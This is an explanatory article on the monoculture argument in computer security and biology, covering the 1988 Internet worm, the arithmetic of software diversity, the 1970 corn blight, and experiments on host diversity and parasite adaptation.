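# Monoculture vulnerability in software and AI foundation models

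## What the monoculture argument claims

In computing, a monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one attack or fault can affect most of them. The word comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop over a wide area. A disease that can infect one plant can then infect nearly all of them. Computer scientists drew the comparison with biology in the late 1980s, and in 2003 a group of security specialists used it to argue against widespread reliance on Microsoft Windows. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where many products are built on a few foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses). The remedy usually proposed is diversity, which means making the systems different enough that no single attack can affect them all. But diversity takes money and effort, and it makes some kinds of loss more likely.

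### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what it should not, and an exploit is a working method of using a particular vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist in a program for years before anyone finds a way to exploit it. Failures are correlated when several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two systems each fail on one day in ten. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one day in a hundred. If both fail on five days in a hundred, their failures are correlated, and a shared vulnerability is one possible cause.

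One way to define a monoculture is by how much software its systems share. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider and Birman, 2008) defines it as an environment where most systems run apparently identical components for some or all services. The paper reports on a 2007 workshop that considered the risk of the US Air Force's plan to put virtually the same programs on all its new desktop computers.

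In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), Dan Geer, principal author of the 2003 report on Microsoft, argued that machines need not be identical to form a monoculture. A monoculture needs "a critical threshold of common vulnerability," he wrote, and people may recognize that threshold only after crossing it. He was answering Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, who had denied that any Windows monoculture existed because every machine had its own patches, firewall rules and antivirus software.

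Geer's test is the better one, because an attacker needs computers to share a flaw, which they can do without running the same product. It also catches cases that counting products would miss. Geer traces a series of attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, to virtually worldwide reliance on a single compiler for ASN.1, the notation that SNMP uses. In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) build the same idea into a model that links each computer directly to its vulnerabilities and leaves programs out. They point out that one exploit could in principle work against two programs with no code in common, although in practice shared vulnerabilities mostly come from shared code or specifications.

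Whether a population is a monoculture depends on the flaw and the date. Geer cites a finding by Qualys, a company that scans networks for flaws, that patching has a half-life, meaning that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each successive interval. If 80 percent of machines begin with a flaw, 40 percent still have it after one half-life and 10 percent after three. A flaw that nobody has made public continues to affect every machine that began with it, which is why Geer saw unknown flaws as the real gamble in a monoculture.

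### How the idea entered computing

On November 2, 1988, a self-copying program broke into computers across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, described how a team at MIT analyzed the program. It attacked only Sun and VAX computers running Berkeley Unix or its derivatives, so most machines on the network were never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that a wider variety of implementations was probably a good thing, and noted the analogy with genetic diversity.

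Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, turned that remark into a general argument. They granted that manufacturers have good reasons to make identical copies: the machines behave consistently, programs move easily between them, and debugging and maintenance are simpler. But a method for breaking into one computer works on every computer with the same configuration. If attackers had to craft each intrusion for a particular machine, the extra effort would make only sites with valuable information worth attacking. To force attackers to do this, Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing details of programs that do not affect what the programs do. They wrote of homogeneous systems and did not use the word "monoculture," although Geer, in his 2005 column *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thought that Forrest was "probably" the first to apply it to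 computers.

### Four premises

The argument assumes that members of the population share flaws, that an exploit works only against the flaw it was built for, that an attack can reach many members, and that losing many members at once is worse than losing the same number a few at a time.

Hardly anyone disputes that copies share flaws. Exploits can also be specific to their targets. *SoK*, a survey of automated software diversity, reports that a wide range of attacks rely on precise knowledge of the target software, and the 1988 program shows how narrow an exploit can be. One of its methods sent an overlong input to a small network service called finger, overwriting part of the machine's memory to run the intruder's code. This worked on VAX machines with one version of Berkeley Unix but failed on Suns.

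However, an attacker can use several exploits at once. The same 1988 program also spread through the mail service, carrying one executable for the VAX and another for the Sun and trying each in turn. Geer observed that later worms combined several routes of entry and left a back door, so machines that had different flaws before infection shared the same one afterwards.

An attack's reach is easy to overestimate because the number of machines that run a program is only an upper limit on the damage. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors in 2003, had grown more doubtful by the time he wrote *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm affected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the rest had updated antivirus software or sat inside locked-down networks.

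Losses that happen at the same time are sometimes worse than the same losses spread out over time. A hospital group that loses the computers in one of its ten hospitals can send patients to the other nine. If it loses the computers in all ten on one night, it has nowhere to send them, and the harm is far more than ten times as great. But ten shops that each lose a day's sales lose about the same total whether or not they lose it on the same day.

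### What diversity does to losses

Take a population that runs several variants of a program. Variant $i$ runs on a share $s_i$ of the machines, and the shares add up to 1. Over some period an attacker finds an exploit for each variant with probability $p$, independently of the others, and an exploit takes down every machine that runs its variant. Let $X_i$ be 1 if variant $i$ falls and 0 if it survives. The share of machines lost is

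$$L = \sum_i s_i X_i$$

and its average and its variance (a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter around the average) are

$$E[L] = p\sum_i s_i = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2.$$

So the average loss is $p$ however many variants there are. With ten variants, an organization loses a tenth as many machines to each flaw, but attackers have ten sets of flaws to search, so the losses happen ten times as often. The Internet engineer Scott Bradner (2004) estimated that an organization with operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code would have only about 10 percent of its machines at risk. That is right for any one flaw, but not for the flaws in all ten systems together.

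Diversity changes the scatter. With $p = 0.1$, one variant gives a variance of 0.09 and four equal variants give 0.0225, which halves the standard deviation from 30 percentage points to 15. The full range of outcomes is more instructive:

| Share of machines lost | One variant | Four equal variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65.61% |
| A quarter | – | 29.16% |
| Half | – | 4.86% |
| Three quarters | – | 0.36% |
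| All | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average loss | 10% | 10% |

With four variants instead of one, the chance of losing every machine falls from 10 percent to 0.01 percent ($0.1^4$), but the chance of losing at least some rises from 10 percent to about 34 percent ($1 - 0.9^4$). Diversity is therefore safer if the disaster is that no machine works, but it more than triples the risk if a single break-in is a disaster, as when every machine holds the same secret or gives access to the same internal network. Cases in between depend on how much loss is tolerable. Four variants cut the chance of losing half or more of the machines from 10 percent to about 5 percent, but a single variant is safer if losing even a quarter of them would be a disaster.

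In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, Geer describes the general choice as one between a probable risk with tolerable losses and an improbable risk with intolerable losses. He compares it to the choice between tough steel, which shows every dent but does not fracture, and brittle steel, which shows no dents until it breaks.

Schneier was considering the case where any single breach counts as a failure when he wrote that a diverse network is less secure because it is open to attacks on any of its components. The Air Force workshop likewise warned that diverse machines raise the risk of one compromised computer opening up a whole enclave, a group of machines on a protected network. Geer's column shows that when one infection is enough, even a small chance of infection per machine matters. If each of $y$ machines has a chance $x$ of infection, the chance of at least one infection is $1-(1-x)^y$.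 In an office of 5,000 machines, this chance passes one half once $x$ reaches about 1 in 7,200.

Unequal shares weaken the effect. Neti and colleagues borrow a set of "diversity numbers" from ecology. One of these, $1/\sum s_i^2$, is the number of variants with equal shares that would give the same variance. They use market shares from 2011, when three operating systems held 91, 6 and 3 percent of desktops and three browsers held 56, 23 and 21 percent. By this measure, the operating systems amount to 1.2 equal variants and the browsers to 2.4. Schneier's remark that two is little better than one is fair for shares like those of the operating systems. It is too pessimistic for an even split, which at $p = 0.1$ cuts the chance of total loss from 10 percent to 1 percent, provided the two variants fail independently.

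*Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* starts from the fact that different products can share vulnerabilities. If there is a 1 percent chance that all four variants share an exploitable flaw, the chance of total loss is at least 1 percent, a hundred times the figure in the table, while the chance of some loss hardly changes. Hidden common flaws therefore affect the benefit of diversity, a lower chance of total loss, much more than its harm, a higher chance of some loss.

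The formula also holds $p$ fixed, though diversity could plausibly raise or lower it. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004), a post on a technology policy blog, argues that common products make attractive targets, in which case splitting the population would lower $p$ for each part. Schneier, however, holds that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert staff. Participants in the Air Force workshop agreed about configuration errors. In a highly diverse system, every machine has to be configured separately and somebody will set one up wrongly, so they advised the Air Force to proceed with uniform desktops and add automatic randomization against flaws in the software itself. They had no data on how many attacks came from configuration errors. If, for illustration, running four variants stretched the staff so thin that $p$ rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the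 average loss would rise by half and the chance of some loss would reach 48 percent, but the chance of total loss would still be only 0.05 percent.

Because diversity leaves the average loss unchanged, an owner with a single machine faces the same chance of loss, $p$, whatever everyone else runs. The gain from diversity therefore goes to whoever bears the joint loss. Freedom to Tinker adds that each new user of a popular product raises the risk for the other users and has no incentive to avoid doing so. Neti and colleagues model the problem as a game between two owners who share a vulnerability that attackers have just used. Switching to other software costs less than continuing to share, but each owner would prefer that the other switch. If switching costs half as much as sharing, and both owners follow the same rule, then in equilibrium each keeps its current software with probability 75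 percent, and both keep it 56 percent of the time. In this model, cheap alternatives are not enough unless the owners coordinate who uses which software.

### When an infection can grow

The discussion so far has assumed that an exploit compromises every machine with the flaw. But a worm or virus has to spread from one machine to the next, and it may die out before it reaches them all. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a letter from two biologists, who observed that the transmission of a computer infection, like that of a biological one, depends on how susceptible the population is.

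Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for the average number of new infections that one case causes when everybody is susceptible. If only a share $s$ of the machines has the flaw, and the worm picks its targets at random, then most of its attempts may land on machines where the exploit fails, and each case causes $R_0 s$ new ones on average. The infection can grow only if

$$R_0 s > 1.$$

If $R_0 = 3$, a figure chosen for illustration, one case in a uniform population leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If the population is split into four equal variants, each case leads to an average of 0.75 new cases, so the chain ends after about four infections in all. If $R_0 = 1{,}000$, also an illustrative figure, each case still causes 250 more with four variants, and the worm spreads through its quarter of the population almost as it would if the whole population were uniform. Stopping it by diversity alone would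 require at least a thousand equal variants.

Diversity therefore reduces both the average loss from a slow worm and the variation in losses, because the exploit no longer reaches every machine with the flaw. The loss formula leaves out this reduction in the average. If the worm is fast, diversity only caps the damage at one variant's share. An attacker who can send the exploit directly to every machine doesn't need a chain of infections, so the threshold gives no protection.

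Patching affects the condition in the same way as diversity, by shrinking $s$. Geer connects this to herd immunity, the point at which enough of a population is immune that an infection cannot spread among the rest. At $R_0 = 3$, two thirds of the machines must be immune, and at $R_0 = 1{,}000$, 99.9 percent must be.

Geer's column also cites a simulation by Sean Gorman of George Mason University in which outcomes worsened sharply once a single platform reached 43 percent of the communicating machines. In the simple condition above, a 43 percent threshold corresponds to an $R_0$ of about 2.3. A faster worm would have a lower threshold, so 43 percent should not serve as a general safety limit.

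Real networks do not mix at random either. If every machine in an office runs the same variant, then $s = 1$ for a worm inside that office, whatever the value of $s$ outside. *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (2005) accounted for the network's shape by using the epidemic threshold, the rate of spread below which an infection dies out. It used a real map of Internet routing and an artificial random network. Even assigning different software to machines at random raised the threshold.

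### Where diversity can go

Everything above concerns diversity across a population, where members run different variants. A designer can also put diversity inside one system or have a system change over time, and the arithmetic differs in each case.

Diversity within one system means running several different programs that do the same job and comparing their answers. Suppose a system runs three programs and acts on the majority answer, and an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each program. The attacker must break at least two, which has a 2.8 percent chance of happening. Unlike diversity across a population, this reduces the average loss, because the two working programs outvote a single broken one. But voting does not keep data secret. If all three programs can read the same confidential file, an attacker who wants the file needs to break only one of them, and has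 a 27 percent chance of doing so.

Diversity over time means that a system keeps changing its form, so what an attacker learned yesterday may be useless today. If a service rotates among four platforms, each with a 10 percent chance of being open to attack, then, as in the table, an attacker has a 34 percent chance of getting in during some part of the rotation and a 0.01 percent chance of staying in throughout. Rotation suits a service whose owners mainly fear a long outage, but not one that holds secrets, because an attacker can copy them during a single turn.

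Specialists call this approach a moving target defense. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight modeled it and argued that in many cases it adds quite limited security against sophisticated attackers. A simple guessing example suggests why. An attacker who must guess which of $N$ equally likely arrangements a system uses, and who never repeats a guess, needs about $N/2$ attempts on average if the arrangement stays fixed. If the system rearranges itself after every attempt, the average only doubles, to $N$.

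Changing software over time looks more promising against an infection that spreads through a whole population. *Anti-fragility to Malware Spreading* models a network whose devices periodically discard their executable code, along with any undetected malware, and install different code. In the model, this drastically increases robustness to spreading malware. Some of the gain probably comes from removing the malware alone, since clearing an infection sooner gives a device less time to infect others, which lowers $R_0$ even if the new code is the same as the old.

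## Whether genetic diversity protects host populations from disease

A parasite can usually infect some genotypes (genetic types) of its host but not others. In a field where every plant is susceptible to a fungus, each infected plant has susceptible neighbors on all sides. If resistant plants are mixed in, many spores land where they cannot grow, so each infection leads to fewer new ones. The resistant plants protect the susceptible plants around them. Biologists call the resulting difference in disease between mixed and uniform populations the monoculture effect.

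The protection a host population gets from mixing genotypes depends on how specific infection is. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* (Paplauskas, 2025) describes two simplified models at opposite ends of the range of specificity. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite has to match its host's genotype precisely, so a strain that infects one genotype cannot infect the others, and a mixture is a strong barrier to disease. In the gene-for-gene model, one strain can infect several host genotypes, and some strains can infect all of them, so a mixture gives no protection against those strains. Real species fall at various points between the two models.

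### The corn blight of 1970

To make hybrid corn seed, companies cross two parent lines and must stop the seed-bearing parent from pollinating itself. They used to do this by pulling off its tassels by hand. From the early 1960s they avoided that labor by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produce no fertile pollen. Cytoplasm is the material of a cell outside its nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its seed parent, so all hybrids made this way carried the Texas type. In *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account written soon after the epidemic, Bauer estimates that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 contained this cytoplasm.

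In the spring of 1970, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, Art Hooker of the University of Illinois pointed out that breeders used many different inbred lines but that the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform." Counting corn varieties would not have revealed the danger, and Geer thought the same of counting differently configured Windows machines.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had rarely reduced American corn yields much before a new strain, race T, adapted to corn with Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969. It produces a toxin that acts selectively on susceptible hosts. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, report that a second fungus with the same specificity and its own toxin appeared at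 about the same time, so two parasites exploited the same weakness.

Between late February and June 1970, race T spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and other southeastern states. Moist winds carried its spores into Kentucky, Tennessee and then the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. In July forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels an acre, but in December they put it at 71.7. Total production fell about 700 million bushels short of the forecast 4.8 billion, or roughly 15 percent. Some fields lost nearly their whole crop.

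Bauer's figures include the effects of a severe drought in some areas, so the blight alone probably caused a loss of somewhat less than 15 percent. Later accounts separate the two less carefully. Bruns attributes the full 15 percent to the blight, at a cost of $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* estimates a 16 percent loss, worth about $8 billion in current terms.

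Even the higher figure is far below the 85 to 90 percent of the crop that was susceptible. Bauer explains that an epidemic also needs a virulent strain and favorable weather, and drought held the disease back in the western Corn Belt. In 1971 the fungus had survived the winter there and was present earlier in the season. Farmers had planted more resistant seed than expected, but Bauer attributes that year's milder outbreak mostly to cool, dry weather in July and August. About 55 percent of the Corn Belt's corn acreage had slight or mild infection, and yields were the highest on record. Seed companies went back to removing tassels. Pataky, a plant pathologist, notes that two years after the epidemic this change was in place and the average yield was 10 percent higher than ever before.

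*Reconsidering the Lessons* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology and that textbooks are wrong to treat it as a grievous error by breeders. Bauer's account partly supports this, since nobody knew that Texas cytoplasm made plants susceptible to this blight when companies adopted it. But Bruns dates the finding of the dangerous strain to 1961, about when the cytoplasm came into wide use. It was bad luck that this particular fungus adapted, but the seed companies' choices had already left most of the crop open to any parasite that could exploit the cytoplasm.

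### What happens when farmers mix varieties

Nobody grew a diverse national corn crop in 1970 for comparison, so the evidence on how much disease a mixture prevents has to come from field trials. Zhu and colleagues (2000) tested mixtures of rice varieties in China against rice blast, another fungal disease. Gibson and Nguyen (2020) write in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* that mixing halved the damage from blast, doubled the yield of one desirable variety and removed the need for fungicides. The doubling applies to that variety, not to the whole field's output, and most mixtures have given smaller benefits. An analysis of 11 studies of stripe rust in wheat found that mixtures reduced the disease by 28 percent on average, but some had more rust than monocultures. Across a wider range of crops, mixtures yield only about 2 to 4 percent more than monocultures,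 though the advantage grows where disease is common.

Gibson and Nguyen searched 15,676 records to find out how general the effect is. They kept 102 studies, which gave 2,004 measurements of the relationship between host diversity and parasitism across 81 combinations of host and parasite. The studies measured parasitism as the share of hosts infected, the number of parasites they carried or the deaths the parasites caused.

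In the experiments, researchers controlled both host diversity and exposure to parasites, so Gibson and Nguyen could divide the level of parasitism in diverse populations by the level in uniform ones. A ratio of 0.58, for example, means 42 percent less parasitism in the diverse populations. The surveys of wild populations had no such treatments to compare, so Gibson and Nguyen calculated the correlation between diversity and parasitism, which is negative if more diverse populations have fewer parasites.

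| Type of study | Studies | Average result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | 42% less parasitism | 31% to 54% less |
| Non-crop experiments | 24 | 18% less parasitism | 1% to 32% less |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | Correlation of −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.15 |

The crop figure rises to 51 percent if each of the 235 crop experiments counts equally, because some studies ran many experiments. A further non-crop experiment did not yield a usable ratio. Crop experiments supplied 1,769 of the 2,004 measurements, so the evidence on other hosts is much more limited than the total suggests. Gibson and Nguyen found no evidence that selective publication of small studies had inflated the results.

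Crops may benefit so much more from diversity because, in 54 of the 55 crop studies, researchers knew how resistant each variety was before mixing them. In 22 of the 25 non-crop studies they did not, so their mixtures could contain many genotypes that were all susceptible. Crop mixtures also worked better when the proportions were unequal, and more than half of the unequal mixtures had a larger share of resistant plants.

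Some of the crop benefit may therefore come from planting resistant varieties rather than from mixing varieties. Suppose a fungus infects 60 percent of the plants in a field of a susceptible variety and none in a field of a resistant one. A half-and-half field would have 30 percent infected even if the resistant plants did not protect their neighbors. With three resistant plants to every susceptible one, the figure would be 15 percent. Infection would have to fall below those figures to show that the mixture itself slowed the disease.

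The non-crop result has some independent support. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019) analyzed 23 non-crop studies, 14 of which were among Gibson and Nguyen's experiments. On a common scale, diversity reduced parasitism by 0.35 standard deviations in their analysis and 0.42 in Gibson and Nguyen's. Ekroth and colleagues found the effect in the field but not in the laboratory, and for microparasites (such as bacteria and viruses) but not macroparasites (such as worms). But Gibson and Nguyen tested 11 possible explanations for the differences between non-crop experiments, including both of these, and found no support for any of them.

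### Wild populations

Although the surveys found almost no relationship between diversity and parasitism on average, the more diverse populations had far fewer parasites in some species and far more in others. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that the same mechanism could produce both patterns. If a population has lost its diversity for reasons unrelated to disease, parasites can spread through it easily. But parasites that mainly attack the most common genotypes give rare ones an advantage, so heavy parasitism can itself make a population more diverse.

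The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Greater diversity was associated with less parasitism in island populations, where chance founding events can determine which genotypes are present, and in threatened species, only three of which were surveyed. Two of the strongest results in the opposite direction came from freshwater snails and their parasitic worms, although other research on these snails indicates that parasites do give rare genotypes an advantage.

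Surveys of natural populations do not show that diversity protects against disease, but they are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one found in experiments. When Gibson and Nguyen compared non-crop experiments with surveys directly, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.91. Because that interval includes zero, the comparison does not establish that diversity works in experiments but fails in nature.

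In a 2025 review, Paplauskas states that Gibson and Nguyen's analysis found no significant relationship between genetic diversity and epidemic size, but their paper reports no separate test of epidemic size. Paplauskas is probably referring to the result for wild populations, the only one of the paper's main averages that was not significant. The experiments do establish that diverse host populations carry fewer parasites on average. The number of parasites is related to the size of an epidemic but does not measure how an outbreak grows and ends.

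### When uniform populations escape

Low diversity does not always lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a host has four genotypes, each parasite strain can infect only one of them, and each case in a fully susceptible population leads to three more. If a single strain reaches a population of just one genotype, there is a one in four chance that it can infect that genotype and spread to most of the population. Otherwise, there is no outbreak. In a population with equal numbers of all four genotypes, the strain can always infect some hosts, but the outbreak soon dies out, as a slow computer worm does among four equally common software variants.

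If all four strains arrive, the uniform population loses its chance of escape, because one of them is certain to match. Uniform hosts are therefore a gamble when parasites are uniform and reliably do badly when parasites are diverse. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, sets out the full pattern:

| | Uniform hosts | Diverse hosts |
|---|---|---|
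| Uniform parasites | Intermediate average, high variability | Low average, low variability |
| Diverse parasites | High average, low variability | Intermediate average, intermediate variability |

In this model, host diversity always lowers average parasitism. It makes outcomes more predictable if the parasites are uniform and less predictable if they are diverse. American corn in the 1960s faced uniform parasites and was safe as long as no matching strain arrived.

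Paplauskas tested the model on 211 comparisons from 48 studies of animals and bacteria, most of them from the two earlier meta-analyses. He corrected some errors in Gibson and Nguyen's data, which did not change their main conclusions. Host diversity reduced average parasitism by 0.29 standard deviations but had no overall effect on variability. For parasites that infect only one host species, the estimates were in the predicted directions. Host diversity was associated with about 42 percent less relative variability when the parasites were uniform and about 84 percent more when they were diverse. Neither estimate was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was ($p = 0.03$).

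This is weak support, partly because one study of bacteria supplied 49 of the 68 comparisons involving uniform, single-host parasites. Also, 99 percent of the comparisons with uniform parasites came from laboratories, while 76 percent of those with diverse parasites came from the field, so the difference in variability could be due to the setting.

The most direct experiment also contradicts part of the model. Ganz and Ebert (2010) exposed cultures of *Daphnia*, a small crustacean, to different numbers of parasite strains. Each culture contained either one host genotype or ten. Among cultures exposed to several strains, those with one genotype had more infection on average than those with ten, as the model predicts. But their infection levels also varied more, whereas the model predicts that they would vary less. There is much better evidence for the claim that diversity lowers average infection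 than for the claim about variability.

### Conditions for protection

Genetic diversity protects hosts most clearly against specialized parasites. In Paplauskas's 2026 analysis, host diversity significantly reduced average parasitism by parasites that infect a single host species, whether the parasites were genetically uniform or diverse. For parasites with several host species, the estimated reductions were smaller and not statistically significant. The number of host species is only a rough measure of specialization, since a parasite confined to one species may still infect every genotype within it. In computing, the 1988 Internet worm resembled a parasite with several host species because it carried working code for two kinds of machine.

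The hosts also have to differ in the trait that the parasite exploits. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) gives the example of the American chestnut, a genetically varied species that a fungus virtually destroyed because its members shared a susceptibility. The council calls such cases unusual. Breeders more often create the problem by relying on one resistance gene over a large area. A crop can also be uniform in height, ripening time and grain quality without being vulnerable, if its plants do not share a susceptibility.

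This may be another reason the surveys of wild populations found so little. They measured diversity with general genetic markers, which do not necessarily reflect resistance to any particular parasite. When Paplauskas separated studies by the source of their diversity, he found a reduction of about half a standard deviation where researchers compared inbred with outbred hosts. The reduction was about the same where they assembled populations from chosen genotypes, though that result was borderline. Natural differences in diversity had almost no effect.

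Finally, the resistant hosts have to stay resistant. The National Research Council notes that when a resistant variety fails, it is usually because natural selection has changed the parasite, not because the variety's own genes have changed.

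## Whether host diversity slows the adaptation of parasites

A mixed host population could reduce infections now, as the crop mixtures did, and it could also delay the evolution of parasites that overcome the hosts' resistance. The delay matters because a mixture that halves infections for twenty seasons is worth much more than one that does so for only two. Gibson and Nguyen's averages measure how much parasitism each population had, but they do not show how long the protection would last.

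### Why a mixture might slow adaptation

Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, modeled a parasite that enters a mixed population. A share $f_R$ of the hosts is resistant, and these hosts belong in equal numbers to $n$ types, each with its own resistance. The parasite can overcome each resistance with one escape mutation, a genetic change that lets it infect hosts of that type. With $i$ escape mutations it can infect a share

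$$(1-f_R) + f_R\,\frac{i}{n}$$

of all hosts. Suppose that 90 percent of hosts are resistant and that $R_0 = 2.5$, so one case would cause 2.5 new ones if every host were susceptible. Without any escape mutation, the parasite can infect only 10 percent of hosts, and each case causes 0.25 new ones. The value of the first mutation depends on the number of types:

| Types of resistance | Hosts open to a parasite with one escape mutation | New infections per case |
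|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.38 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 21.25% | 0.53 |

A single mutation is enough for a parasite to start an epidemic when there are one or two host types, but when there are four or more, the mutant's descendants die out unless one of them soon acquires another mutation.

These figures assume that escape mutations don't slow the parasite's reproduction, but they often do. If each one cuts the rate by 20 percent, a parasite with eight of them reproduces at 17 percent of its original rate. It can infect every host, but each case causes only 0.42 new ones.

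Diversity also helps the parasite. With eight types of resistance instead of one, eight different mutations are useful to it, so a useful mutation appears about eight times as often. Chabas and colleagues therefore could not tell in advance which effect would be larger. In their calculations across a wide range of cases, more diversity always made the parasite less likely to establish itself. This protection was weaker when hosts of the same type lived close together, because a mutant then mostly met hosts it could infect.

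A mixture can fail in two main ways. Susceptible hosts may keep the parasite multiplying long enough for the right mutation to appear, or the parasite may evolve into a generalist that can infect several types at once.

### Parasites raised on one host and on several

Agha, Gross and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation of a Chytrid Parasite to Its Cyanobacterial Host Is Hampered*, tested whether host diversity slows adaptation in a chytrid, a microscopic fungus that kills cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria that form blooms in lakes). The parasite had lived on one host strain for nine years. The researchers divided it among cultures of that strain, cultures of two new strains grown separately, and cultures containing an equal mixture of six new strains. They started five cultures of each kind and lost one. Every two weeks for 200 days, they moved the parasites to fresh hosts, so that the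 parasites could evolve but the hosts could not. The parasites went through roughly 130 to 200 generations, at one every 1 to 1.5 days.

The parasite initially did worse on the new hosts than on its original one. After 200 days, its transmission had improved on both single strains, relative to its transmission on the original host ($p = 0.037$ and $p = 0.036$). Agha and colleagues detected no such improvement on the mixture ($p = 0.263$). But the number of infections on each infected host rose, so the parasite did adapt to the mixture in one way.

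Agha and colleagues conclude that diversity prevents adaptation or at least slows it. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which rests on four or five cultures of each kind and two results with p-values only just below 0.05. They also report no direct test of whether transmission improved less on the mixture than on the single strains. However, an earlier experiment they cite found the same pattern in a chytrid that attacks diatoms, which makes the conclusion more believable.

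Bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) allow a more precise test. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of phage DNA called spacers. If a phage with a matching sequence enters the cell, CRISPR cuts up the phage's DNA. A one-letter mutation in the matching sequence can often let a phage escape that spacer, but it doesn't help the phage against bacteria with other spacers.

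van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, collected 48 clones of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that had CRISPR immunity to the same phage. They grew each clone alone and in mixtures of 6, 12, 24 and 48 clones. Half the bacteria in every culture were a competing strain that resisted the phage by a change to its surface. The researchers then added a billion phages and followed the cultures for three days.

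The phage stayed abundant in 44 of the 48 cultures with a single clone, and in 43 of them it evolved within two days to overcome the clone's immunity. Such evolution became rarer as the number of clones rose, and the researchers found none in the mixtures of 24 and 48 clones. The phage quickly died out in every 48-clone mixture.

Every clone was resistant at the start, so a difference in initial susceptibility cannot explain these results. Chabas and colleagues later measured the escape rate for the same phage at about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per target each time it replicates. At that rate, a billion phages would probably include a few hundred that could already infect any given clone. Such a mutant could infect half of all the bacteria in a single-clone culture but only about 1 percent in a 48-clone mixture, where it had little chance of multiplying.

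A mixture might also do well only because it includes one clone that the phage can't overcome. The phage never escaped five of the clones, three of which carried several spacers against it. To account for this, van Houte and colleagues compared how well each mixture and its best clone, grown alone, did against the competing strain. The mixtures had a growth advantage of about 50 percent over their best clones. The researchers saw a similar effect of diversity in a second bacterium, *Streptococcus thermophilus*. According to *Dynamics of immune memory and learning in bacterial communities*, later experiments also found that phages are more likely to die out when spacers are diverse relative to the phages.

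But diversity gave no protection against a phage with an anti-CRISPR gene, which disables the immune system itself. That phage persisted no matter how many clones the bacteria came from. The clones recognized different sequences but used the same machinery to attack them, much as the corn varieties of 1970 shared the same cytoplasm. The researchers had inserted the gene into this phage, although anti-CRISPR genes also evolve in nature.

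### The share of resistant hosts

No host in the *Pseudomonas* cultures was susceptible to the original phage, whereas most real populations contain some susceptible hosts. In the model of Chabas and colleagues, a parasite that cannot mutate fails to establish itself if the resistant share of a well-mixed population exceeds the herd immunity threshold, $1 - 1/R_0$, which is 60 percent when $R_0 = 2.5$. A parasite that can mutate may still survive above this threshold if an escape mutant appears before the original strain dies out. Its chance of survival depends on how often escape mutations arise and how much they help the parasite.

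Resistant hosts give a parasite fewer chances to mutate because they reduce the number of infections. If 65 percent of hosts are resistant, each case of the original strain causes 0.875 new ones, and a single infection leads to an average of eight infections before the chain ends. If 90 percent are resistant, the average is 1.3.

Resistance also makes each escape mutation more valuable to the parasite. If 10 percent of hosts are resistant, a mutant that can infect every host has only 11 percent more hosts than the original strain, and a 20 percent cut in its reproduction would more than cancel that gain. If 65 percent are resistant, the mutant has nearly three times as many hosts. Evolution is therefore most likely to rescue the parasite at intermediate levels of resistance, usually near the threshold, because escape mutations are nearly useless when resistance is rare and scarce when almost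 every host is resistant.

Chabas and colleagues mixed susceptible *Pseudomonas* with one resistant clone at a time, raising the resistant share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points. They tested eight clones, with 96 cultures of each mixture, and added about 300 phages to each of the more than 8,000 cultures. A day later, escape phages were most common at intermediate shares of resistant bacteria, although their frequency varied substantially between clones. An experiment with a different phage, which attacks *S. thermophilus*, gave a consistent result.

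The most dangerous share of resistant hosts varies from case to case. Extending the model to cover an epidemic's growth after it had taken hold moved the peak to a lower share. The number of parasites that arrive also matters, and larger doses of phage produced escape mutants more often.

Their other experiment started every treatment with half the bacteria resistant and varied only the number of resistant clones, using one, two, four or eight. The phage multiplied in every treatment because it could always infect the susceptible half. But escape mutants became much less common as diversity increased, and phages with several escape mutations appeared more often when diversity was low. This is the clearest evidence that diversity slows adaptation, because every treatment began with the same proportion of susceptible bacteria.

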